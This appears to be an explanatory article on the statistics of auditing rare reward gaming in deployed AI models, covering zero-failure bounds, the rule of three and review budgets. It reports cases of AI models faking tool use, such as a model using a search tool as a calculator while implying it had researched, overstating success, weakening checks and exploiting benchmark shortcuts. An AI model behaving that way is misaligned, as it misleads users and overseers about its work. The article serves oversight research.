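# Statistical power for detecting rare reward gaming with a limited audit budget

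## Gaming rates, audit samples and review budgets

Reward gaming, which many sources call reward hacking, is behaviour by an AI model that scores well on the measure its developers use to train or judge it, without doing what that measure is meant to represent. It arises because developers can seldom measure what they want directly and have to use proxies. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the usual ones: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and passing unit tests for working code. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so where the proxy differs from the aim, a model can learn to score well on the proxy without achieving the aim.

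The term also covers what models do after training. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task. Rogero cites an analysis in which the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions and found agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe.

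An audit for reward gaming uses a sample of a deployed model's outputs to determine whether gaming happens and how often. Gaming may occur in only one output in several thousand, and the reviewers who can confirm a case may have time to read only a few thousand outputs. A sample of that size can easily contain one gamed output or none, and the auditor still has to draw a defensible conclusion from it.

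### Calculator hacking

In one documented case, GPT-5.1 Thinking, a model OpenAI deployed in ChatGPT in November 2025, would use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5-series releases they studied. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), classes it as a form of reward hacking, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model had learned to invoke search superficially. A measure that treats a search call as a sign of a well-researched answer would credit such a reply, although the model had looked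 nothing up.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, lists what appears to be the same behaviour among the deceptive behaviours, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". OpenAI's automated graders found it in only about 35 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4.

The reply itself shows very little sign of the behaviour. The sum may be correct, in which case the user has no reason to complain. Someone has to compare the tool call with what the model led the user to believe to recognise the case. Deployment logs do not record the true reward, which is whether the model did the intended thing. User ratings cannot substitute for it, because a model can game them too.

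Researchers can avoid this problem in an artificial setting. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and wrote a program that records each time a model uses one. They chose this method because human inspection does not scale and judgements by language models can be unreliable. In a commercial product, nobody has planted the loopholes, so the rate has to come from outputs that someone has reviewed.

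### What the rate counts

The gaming rate is p = G/N, where N is the number of outputs in a defined population and G is the number of those outputs that are gamed. Both N and G depend on choices the auditor makes before reading any outputs.

The population is a stated set of outputs from a particular model, product and date range, minus any the auditor excludes. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, Enterprise accounts, the API and the coding product Codex. They write that their production rates are most representative of this filtered slice. Calculator hacking might be more or less common among Enterprise customers, and reviewing more conversations from the slice would not show which. Hand-picked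 prompts distort the population much more. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI also reports results on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The unit counted matters just as much. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly, graded only the model's final reply, and gave rates per 100,000 replies. Roth and colleagues count a whole run of consecutive games as hacked if the model took a planted shortcut in any one of them. These conventions can give very different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 messages in 100,000 agent runs of ten messages each, and 200 messages, or 1 in 5,000, are gamed. If each gamed message is in a different run, 1 run in 500 is gamed. If the gamed messages fill entire runs, only 20 runs are gamed, and the rate per run is 1 in 5,000, the same as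 the rate per message. Some clustering is likely. In ten-game runs of Wordle, Roth and colleagues found that a model that had used the planted answer once almost certainly used it again.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as gaming within a unit. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 runs by coding agents on long software tasks. The agent took some step towards an exploit in 13.8% of runs, submitted work containing a deliberate bypass of the checks in 10.2%, and earned the reward through a bypass in none. Any of these three figures could be reported as the gaming rate. According to *BenchShield* (2026), benchmarks differ on whether reward hacking includes a failed exploit attempt, or a legitimate solution that follows an abandoned one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, says that a defensible report includes the unit of analysis,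 the number of independent runs, the model's opportunity to inspect the tests, and the rule for deciding what is an exploit. Read strictly, the definition of reward gaming given above excludes attempts that earn nothing. An auditor who wants to study a model's inclinations can include them if the rule is settled before the first review.

Below, an output is one reply or one complete agent run, and a gamed output is one in which reward gaming occurred.

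### Reviews and suspicion scores

The review budget, n, is the number of outputs that can receive a trusted label, meaning a verdict of gamed or clean that the auditor is prepared to count. Time usually limits n, since 3,000 reviews at five minutes each take 250 hours. Agent runs can be far longer than chat replies. In the study by Desai and colleagues, agents wrote an average of roughly 150,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, about the length of a novel, not counting the files and tool results they read.

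Auditors therefore use a suspicion score, an automatic number that takes little effort to compute, to rank outputs by how likely they are to be gamed and to help decide which to review. They flag outputs above a chosen threshold and leave the rest unflagged. Desai and colleagues had a language model score each run from 0 to 1, where about 0.3 meant a first exploit-like action and 0.85 or more meant a deliberate bypass in the submitted work.

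Flagged runs need review because most of them may be false alarms. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on a small coding agent, searched 2,499 runs using deliberately broad rules for suspicious commands and edits. The rules flagged 546 runs, of which a language-model judge classed 31 (5.7%) as hacks. Many of the others were flagged because of ordinary debugging or added regression tests. The search gives no count of hacks among the 1,953 unflagged runs.

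The same threshold can also produce different false-alarm rates with different scoring models. Quan and colleagues had several language models score the same collection of transcripts and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all the scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the clean transcripts, and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. In a log of a million outputs, nearly all of them clean, even the 2.2% rate would produce about 22,000 false alarms, roughly seven times as many as a team with a budget of 3,000 reviews could check.

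### A log of one million outputs

Most of the calculations use one invented case. A company has logged 1,000,000 outputs from a deployed model, of which 200 are gamed, and its auditor has a budget for 3,000 reviews. A suspicion score flags 10,000 of the outputs.

| | Outputs | Gamed | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 160 | 1.6% (1 in 62.5) |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 40 | 0.004% (1 in 24,750) |
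| Whole log | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |

This is a good score because it puts 80% of the gamed outputs into 1% of the log and flags slightly under 1% of the clean ones. But before the audit, the auditor knows only the first column of figures. The audit is meant to estimate the counts of gamed outputs, and the auditor can't tell beforehand whether the unflagged part holds 40 of them or 4,000. Until label errors are introduced, the calculations assume that every review gives the correct verdict.

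### Three questions and the samples they need

An auditor may want to know whether gaming occurs at all, how often it occurs, or whether its rate is below some limit. People tend to treat these as the same question, but a sample that is excellent for answering one can be useless for another. Williams and colleagues first search the outputs for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and only then freeze a grading procedure for each known kind and count the instances.

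The arithmetic for all three starts from the binomial model. If an auditor draws n outputs at random and each has probability p of being gamed, the number X of gamed outputs in the sample follows

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. The average of X is np. With p = 1% and n = 100 the average is one gamed output, yet the sample contains none with probability 36.6%, exactly one with probability 37.0%, and three or more with probability 7.9%. Strictly, the formula holds for draws with replacement. For 3,000 draws from a million the difference is negligible.

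One confirmed case is enough to show that gaming occurs, so the auditor may look wherever cases are likely. Reviewing 3,000 randomly chosen flagged outputs would find 48 gamed ones on average, compared with 0.6 if the reviews were spread evenly over the whole log. The relevant property of such an audit is its power, the probability that it detects gaming that is present. With a gaming rate of p = 1%, 100 random reviews give a power of 63%. Sheahan and Carroll report that a sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one event if the true rate is roughly 0.003%. Power is low for very rare failures. OpenAI concedes that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a run of a million, and the chance is about 10% by the binomial formula.

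Measuring how often gaming occurs is more demanding, since every output must have a known, non-zero chance of selection. If an auditor reviews only flagged outputs and reports the share that are gamed, the estimate will settle near 1.6%, eighty times the true rate, and reviewing more flagged outputs won't correct it. This is bias, the average error of an estimate over many repetitions of the same audit. Variance is the spread of the estimate across those repetitions. If two auditors each draw 100 outputs at random from a population with a 1% gaming rate, one may report 0% and the other 3% without either having made a mistake. The typical size of this spread, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula Desai and colleagues use for their error bars. Here it is about one percentage point, as large as the gaming rate. Sampling the whole log evenly therefore gives an unbiased estimate, but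 a very noisy one when the behaviour is rare.

An auditor who only needs to know that the rate is below a limit, say 1 in 1,000, can use an upper bound instead of an exact estimate. The 95% upper bound is the highest gaming rate at which a count as low as the one observed would occur at least 5% of the time. One gamed output in 100 random reviews gives an estimate of 1% and an upper bound of about 4.7%. The 95% is the confidence level, which means that over many audits, bounds computed this way are at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. A bound for the whole log also requires some evidence about all of it. Even 10,000 reviews covering every flagged output would not show how many of the other 990,000 outputs are gamed.

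Williams and colleagues tested a claim of this type, that no new kind of misalignment had appeared in GPT-5.4's traffic at or above a detectable rate. They assumed that their search would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample, allowed for up to ten such kinds, and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest detectable rate was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. Sheahan and Carroll could expect to see behavior at nearly the same rate once with a seventh of the data. Most of the extra data is needed because Williams and colleagues required ten occurrences instead of one, and their claim still depends on the assumption that ten are enough for the search to detect.

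## What a sample with no gamed outputs shows

If the log of one million outputs contains 200 gamed ones, an auditor who reviews 3,000 outputs drawn at random has about a 55% chance of finding no gaming, which makes this the most likely result. The sample rate of zero is therefore not the true rate. A clean sample is still evidence against high rates, because a log with many gamed outputs would very rarely yield 3,000 clean draws, and the zero-failure bound quantifies that evidence.

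### Deriving the rule of three

If a share p of the outputs is gamed, one random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls as p rises. The 95% zero-failure bound is the p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact answer:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Logarithms show why this is close to 3/n. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of the first equation gives

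n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and p ≈ 3/n. Both approximations raise the result, so 3/n is always slightly higher than the exact bound.

With n = 3,000, the bound is 1 in 1,000, five times the true rate of 1 in 5,000. The clean sample is compatible with up to about 1,000 gamed outputs in the log, which actually has 200. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take 15,000 clean reviews, and a sample of that size would be clean only 5% of the time. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* (Scholz, 2007) uses the same figures to show that such a study is hard to plan, advising the reader to run 3,000 trials and "hope for the best" to establish a bound of 0.001.

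The rule became known in medicine through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), which also cites a 1981 note by Louis on the same problem, retells the paper's main example. An established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The bound for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one, so the clean record is no evidence that the new agent is safer. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report series of operations without complications. For smaller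 samples, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, and found it to be within about 1% of the exact value from n = 3 upwards.

Other confidence levels change only the number inside the logarithm. For 99% confidence, ln 0.01 ≈ −4.605, so the upper bound is about 4.6/n. Many papers and programs instead report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. Its upper end is about 3.7/n, since ln 0.025 ≈ −3.689. With no gamed outputs, the lower end is zero and the true rate cannot be below it, so only the 2.5% risk at the upper end remains. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that the nominal 95% interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence.

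| Clean reviews (n) | 3/n | Exact 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | Exact 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.50% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.62% | 4.50% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.994% | 1.22% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | 0.368% | 0.459% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | 0.123% | 0.153% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.00999% | 0.0123% | 0.0153% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.000999% | 0.00123% | 0.00154% |
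| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0000999% | 0.000123% | 0.000154% |

All these figures assume the auditor fixed n in advance, drew the outputs at random, and labelled them correctly. They also assume the outputs are independent, but several messages from one agent run may not be.

### Why the usual error bar fails

The textbook interval for a proportion, based on the normal distribution, is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the gamed share of the sample and n is the sample size. When p̂ is zero, so is the square root, and the interval runs from 0 to 0 at any sample size. Desai and colleagues found no rewarded bypass in 1,300 coding runs. For those runs, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, while the zero-failure bound is 0.23% if the runs are independent.

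The formula also fails when the sample contains one gamed output. For one in 3,000, it gives an interval from −0.03% to 0.0987%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is lower than the 0.0998% that the exact method gives for a sample with no gamed outputs. These errors arise because the formula treats the count's distribution as symmetric. A count that averages around one is strongly skewed, since it can't fall below zero but can easily reach three or four.

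### One, two or three gamed outputs

If the sample contains x gamed outputs, the exact upper bound is the rate p at which x or fewer would occur 5% of the time. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and the zero-failure bound is its simplest case, x = 0. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) reports that none of the other popular non-Bayesian methods leads to 3/n.

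When p is small, the calculation depends almost entirely on λ = np, the average number of gamed outputs in a sample of that size. For one find, the probabilities of zero and one have to add up to 5%:

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.05

The solution is λ ≈ 4.74, so the bound is about 4.7/n. Finding two gamed outputs adds λ²/2 inside the bracket and raises the bound to 6.3/n. Finding three also adds λ³/6 and raises it to 7.8/n. For 3,000 reviews, these bounds are 0.158%, 0.210% and 0.258%. Statistical software can compute the exact bound for x gamed outputs in n reviews as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x.

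Finding one gamed output instead of none raises the upper bound on the gaming rate by more than half and adds a lower bound. Scholz gives the lower bound as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), roughly 0.05/n, which is about 1 in 58,000 for a sample of n = 3,000. One gamed output in 3,000 is therefore compatible with rates from 1 in 58,000 to 1 in 630. Each bound has a 5% risk of error, so the range has 90% confidence.

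Statisticians call the method exact because its true confidence level is at least the stated 95%. Scholz mentions alternatives that give shorter intervals, with true levels sometimes above 95% and sometimes below it, but prefers the more cautious exact method for rare accidents and defects.

### The probability that the rate is low

The calculation gives the probability of a clean sample at a particular gaming rate, which can be very different from the probability of that rate given a clean sample. It therefore does not support the conclusion that, after 3,000 clean reviews, there is a 95% probability that the gaming rate is below 0.1%.

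Suppose that 990 of 1,000 deployed models game 0.11% of their outputs, slightly more than the 0.1% bound, and the other ten never game. Auditors review 3,000 outputs from each model. About 36 of the 990 produce clean samples by chance, and the ten that never game always do. Nearly four in five clean samples therefore come from models whose rate is above the bound. The method still works as specified, because its bound was too low in only about 36 of 1,000 audits.

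Assigning probabilities to the rate itself requires Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the audit. A common choice is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which carries about as much information as having already reviewed *a* + *b* outputs and found *a* of them gamed. After *n* reviews that find no gaming, the parameters become *a* and *b* + *n*.

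"A Look at the Rule of Three" (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) uses the uniform prior, a = b = 1, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The rate then has a 95% probability of being below about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the confidence bound. The Jeffreys prior, a = b = 0.5, is another standard choice and gives a bound of only about 1.9/n. For 3,000 clean reviews, the bound is 0.1% with the uniform prior and 0.064% with the Jeffreys prior.

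Statisticians call both priors noninformative and normally expect the choice between them to matter little. With 50 gamed outputs in the sample, it would hardly matter whether the prior contributed one more or half of one. With none, the prior's contribution is the only one. The Jeffreys prior also puts about 2% of its probability on rates below 0.1%, compared with 0.1% for the uniform prior, and a clean sample eliminates nearly everything above that region. The gap closes quickly as gamed outputs turn up:

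| Gamed outputs in 3,000 | Exact 95% bound | 95% point, uniform prior | 95% point, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.064% |
| 1 | 0.158% | 0.158% | 0.130% |
| 2 | 0.210% | 0.210% | 0.184% |
| 3 | 0.258% | 0.258% | 0.234% |

Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* gives an interval of 0.1/n to 4.7/n after one find. The upper end matches the exact bound only by coincidence, because Cook's interval is two-sided and uses the Jeffreys prior.

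Winkler and colleagues argue that neither prior is credible for rare events, since each gives even odds that the rate is above 50%. They recommend a prior based on what is already known. For the contrast agent, they chose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, this prior gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% upper limit from the rule of three.

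Their case against the standard priors is convincing, but most of that reduction comes from the prior and very little from the patient data. Before anyone has received the new agent, their fitted prior already gives about an 80% probability that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. An auditor who built a similar prior from clean audits of earlier models would be assuming that the new model behaves like them. Calculator hacking was a new behaviour when it appeared in GPT-5.1 Thinking, and such a prior would have lowered the bound just as the rate went up. For an audit meant to catch new behaviour, the confidence bound is the safer figure to report, with any Bayesian figure and its prior given beside it.

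### Using the bound as an estimate

Multiplying the 0.1% bound by the size of the log gives 1,000 gamed outputs, which is the largest number the sample leaves plausible and shouldn't be reported as the likely number. For a single best guess, Scholz describes pretending that the next trial will produce the first case, which gives 1/(n + 1), or 0.033% here. Used as an upper bound, that figure has a confidence of only about 63%. The average rate under the Jeffreys prior after the clean sample is 0.017%. The true rate in the running example, 0.02%, lies between these two estimates, but an auditor can't tell from a clean sample which is closer.

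Treating the bound as an estimate can distort later calculations, even when it is done out of caution. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that bound as the actual rate gives the baby about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using the average rate from their own prior gives about 5%. The bound more than halves the estimated chance because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

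People also misuse the rule to predict the next sample. Tuyl and colleagues call it incorrect to treat three as an upper limit on the number of events in a future sample of the same size. The limit applies to the average over many such samples. If the gaming rate were 3/n, the next n outputs would contain more than three gamed ones about 35% of the time.

### When the log is the whole population

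The binomial formula treats the outputs as draws from an endless supply. A log is finite, and every clean review leaves fewer places for gamed outputs to be. If the log has N outputs, of which G are gamed, the probability that n draws without replacement are all clean is

C(N − G, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^G

where the approximation holds when G is small compared with the unreviewed part of the log. The bound is the largest G for which this probability is still above 5%. For 3,000 clean reviews in a million it is 996 gamed outputs, compared with 998 from the binomial formula. The correction becomes useful when the sample is a sizeable part of the population. Scholz works through a batch of 200 rocket motors. If 40 motors pass their tests, then with 95% confidence at most 12 in the batch are defective, whereas the binomial formula would allow 14.

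If the auditor reviewed half of the million outputs in the log and found no gaming, the bound would be four gamed outputs. The bound would fall to zero after 950,000 clean outputs, because a single gamed output would have had a 95% chance of being among those reviewed. Reviewing the whole log would remove the remaining uncertainty about it.

Auditing all million outputs and finding no gaming would still leave some uncertainty about the model. Those outputs are only a sample of what the model might produce, so the upper bound on the gaming rate for future outputs under the same conditions is still 3 in 1,000,000. A company can use the finite-population bound to assess whether past customers received gamed work, but it needs the binomial bound to decide whether to keep the model in service.

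### Two zeros in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on multi-step jobs such as searching server logs or training a small classifier. An honest solution was always available, but so were shortcuts, such as a metadata file containing the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited a shortcut in 13.9% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each did so in 0.0%.

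The design implies that each zero rests on 275 observations. Each model attempted ten instances in each of four task families. Every family has six steps, and Thaman counts each separately scored step as one observation, which makes 240. Chains of dependent steps, each counted once, add the other 35. For 275 clean observations, the one-sided 95% bound is 1.1%, and the upper end of the two-sided interval is 1.3%, the figure Thaman reports for both models.

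That agreement is good evidence for 275, but the benchmark's family rates for other models, some as low as 0.3%, don't fit it. With a total of 275, each family would have about 69 observations, so the lowest possible nonzero rate would be 1.4%. If each of the 40 instances counted only once, the total would be 75 and the upper end of the interval would be 4.8%. Even 275 may overstate the number of independent observations if the steps within an instance resemble one another.

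The bound applies only to the standard versions of these tasks, run with Thaman's prompt and tools in an environment without special protections. It does not cover Claude's work for customers or the benchmark's harder variants, which offer the same shortcuts but take more work to complete honestly. On those variants, Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 1.8% and Opus 4.5 had one of 1.2%, although Thaman notes that such increases are not statistically significant for a single model. With only 275 observations, a model that gamed 1 run in 5,000 would also score 0.0% about 95% of the time.

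Both zero counts depend on the automatic rules used to flag exploits. Thaman checked these rules by reading 50 random unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. The 95% upper bound on the rate of missed exploits among unflagged runs is therefore 5.8%, several times the bound on the exploit rate itself. For this reason, Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds.

### Separate bounds for many kinds of gaming

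Auditors often look for several kinds of gaming at once, such as edited tests, invented citations and false claims of success. If they report a separate 95% bound for each kind they didn't find, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can exceed 5%. Suppose ten kinds each occur in slightly more than 0.1% of outputs, independently of one another. Each has nearly a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 3,000 outputs, so the chance that at least one is absent is about 40%. The auditor would then report an upper bound of 0.1% for it, which is too low.

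The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk equally among the kinds. For m kinds, the bound is −ln(0.05/m)/n. With 3,000 reviews, the bound is 0.18% for ten kinds (5.3/n) and 0.25% for a hundred (7.6/n). Williams and colleagues' detectable rate of 1 in 35,000 is consistent with this approach. At that rate, their 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average, and the probability of containing fewer than the required ten would be 0.5%, which is the 5% risk divided among ten kinds.

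No correction is necessary if the auditor checked every output for all the kinds of gaming and found none. The share of outputs with at least one of those kinds is then bounded by 3/n, and so is the share with each kind. If 3/n is 0.1%, adding up separate bounds for ten kinds would give 1% instead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures compounds their pessimism beyond the intended 5% level.

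## Sample sizes for finding, measuring and comparing rare rates

The zero-failure bound is used to interpret a sample the auditor already has. Before the audit, the auditor must decide how many outputs to review, which depends heavily on the aim. If 1 output in 10,000 is gamed, an auditor needs a random sample of about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of finding a gamed one. Measuring the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million outputs. Distinguishing that rate from one twice as high takes about 230,000 outputs from each of two models.

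### Finding at least one gamed output

Since n random reviews all miss the gaming with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, their power to detect it is

power = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the required number of reviews:

n = ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − power) / p

For small p, that is about 1.6/p for 80% power, 3/p for 95% and 4.6/p for 99%.

| Gaming rate | Reviews for 80% power | Reviews for 95% power | Reviews for 99% power |
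|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8,047 | 14,978 | 23,024 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 160,943 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,609,438 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

In the running example, a random sample of 3,000 has a 55% chance of being clean, so its power is only 45%. Reaching 95% power takes about 15,000 reviews, or 1,250 hours at five minutes each.

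One gamed output may not be convincing, since a reviewer could have misread it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least two, the sample must contain 4.7 on average, which takes about 23,700 reviews if 1 in 5,000 outputs is gamed. Finding at least ten with the same probability requires an average of 15.7, or about 78,500 reviews.

### An audit scheme that needs only 17 audits

By the same formula, a very small audit can be enough if failures are common. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question researchers at AI companies to check that they understand the work they are responsible for, much of which AI systems now write. They calculate that 17 audits a quarter would have a 99% chance of uncovering at least one failure if 25% of contributions would fail. The chance that all 17 pass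 is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.75%. Sixteen audits would fall just short of 99%.

A 25% failure rate is a reasonable assumption for detecting a systematic loss of understanding across an organisation, where one failure is enough to trigger closer scrutiny. But the number of audits needed for 99% power rises quickly as failures become less common, from 17 at a failure rate of 25% to 44 at 10% and 90 at 5%. At a rate of 1 in 5,000, it would take about 23,000 audits, and 17 would have a 0.34% chance of finding a failure. Even in the organisational setting, 17 passes would leave failure rates of up to 16% plausible at 95% confidence.

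Bodkin and colleagues assume random selection and independent failures in their calculation, and they recommend using signs of risk to choose audits when failures are less common. Their scheme also lets auditors choose contributions for importance or novelty. An organisation that wants the 99% figure therefore has to select all 17 contributions at random and treat any chosen for other reasons as extra. If several of the 17 come from one team that has lost track of its work, they may pass or fail together, which would lower the real power.

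### Measuring the rate

One gamed output says little about how often gaming happens. To plan a measurement, the auditor can divide the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), by p. The result is the relative standard error, which expresses the error as a share of the rate:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Relative error is more useful than absolute error here because an error of 0.1 percentage points is tiny for a rate of 20% but five times the true rate in the running example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the probabilities of interest span many orders of magnitude, that underestimates can hide real failures, and that overestimates can cause false alarms or misdirect auditing effort. Williams and colleagues also care more about large multiplicative errors in their forecasts than about absolute errors.

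The product np is the expected number of gamed outputs in the sample, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many gamed outputs the auditor finds. Hanley's course notes *intensity rates* (2022) therefore recommend planning a study by the number of events it should observe. The idea goes back at least to 1879, when Abbe worked out how many blood cells users of a new Zeiss microscope had to count to get a sufficiently precise estimate.

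| Gamed outputs found | Relative standard error | 95% interval for the average count | Reviews at 1 in 5,000 | Reviews at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.1 to 10.2 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 25 | 20% | 16 to 37 | 125,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 81 to 122 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 400 | 5% | 362 to 441 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

"10% precision" usually means a relative standard error of 10%, which requires finding about 100 cases of gaming. The 95% interval then extends about 20% either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to 10% either side requires about 400 cases, because halving the error takes four times as many.

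*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to reproduce a passage of its training text almost word for word. It gives sample sizes for both finding and measuring this behavior. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. Estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 samples, and 1% takes about 10 million.

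The approximation also matches published results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) generated 512,000 short texts with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and ran a profanity classifier on them. At its strictest threshold, the classifier flagged a share of 0.0000859, or 44 texts. The reported relative standard error is 15.07%, and 1/√44 is 15.08%. Half a million automatically labelled samples therefore gave only a moderately precise rate. The paper estimates that reaching 10% precision for an event with a probability of one in a billion would take about 100 billion samples.

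In the running example, 3,000 random reviews contain 0.6 gamed outputs on average, so the standard error is about 1.3 times the rate. Reducing it to 10% of the rate takes 500,000 reviews, 33 times as many as finding one gamed output with 95% power. Those reviews would take over 41,000 hours and cover half the log. If the company only wants to know how many outputs in this log are gamed, it can multiply the standard error by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of reviews and N is the size of the log, because the reviewed part is no longer uncertain. About 333,000 reviews are enough in that case. Estimating the rate at which the model will game future outputs still takes 500,000.

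All these plans depend on a guess at p. If the auditor plans for 1 in 5,000 and the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the 500,000 reviews will find about 25 gamed outputs instead of 100, and the relative standard error will be 20%.

### Telling one rate from another

Testing whether a new model games more often than the old one is simplest when the old rate is known precisely. Suppose the old model gamed 1 output in 5,000 and the auditor reviews 22,500 random outputs from the new one. If the rate has not changed, the sample will contain 4.5 gamed outputs on average. Hanley works through a test with this average. Ten or more events would occur by chance 1.7% of the time, and nine or more would occur 4.0% of the time, so a test that allows a 2.5% risk of falsely reporting an increase must require at least ten. If the rate has tripled, the average is 13.5 and the count reaches ten with probability 87%,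 which is the test's power to detect a tripling.

The old rate is usually an estimate too, and its error adds to that of the new one. A convenient approximation compares the square roots of the counts, because the standard deviation of a random count grows with its average, while that of its square root stays close to 0.5. The difference between the square roots of two independent counts therefore has a standard deviation of about √0.5, or 0.71. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations, so the square roots of the two expected counts have to differ by 2.8 × 0.71, or about 2.

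*Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, a guide based largely on the statistician Gerald van Belle's rules of thumb, gives the resulting formula. If the higher rate is R times the lower one and the samples are the same size, the expected number of finds in the sample with the lower rate must be

4 / (√R − 1)²

Detecting a doubling requires about 23.3 expected finds (4/0.1716) in the lower-rate sample and about 47 in the other. If the lower rate is 1 in 10,000, that means reviewing about 233,000 outputs from each model, or 466,000 in total.

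| Higher rate divided by lower rate | Expected finds, lower rate | Expected finds, higher rate | Outputs per model if the lower rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 287 | 359 | 2,870,000 |
| 1.5 | 79 | 119 | 792,000 |
| 2 | 23 | 47 | 233,000 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 22 | 74,600 |

Other approximations give slightly different answers. A logarithm-based formula in the same guide requires 25 finds instead of 23 to detect a doubling. Van Belle's "Rule of 50" requires 50 events in the control group to detect a halving of risk, which is close to the 47 above because a halving is the same comparison in reverse. The guide warns that such figures are very rough estimates.

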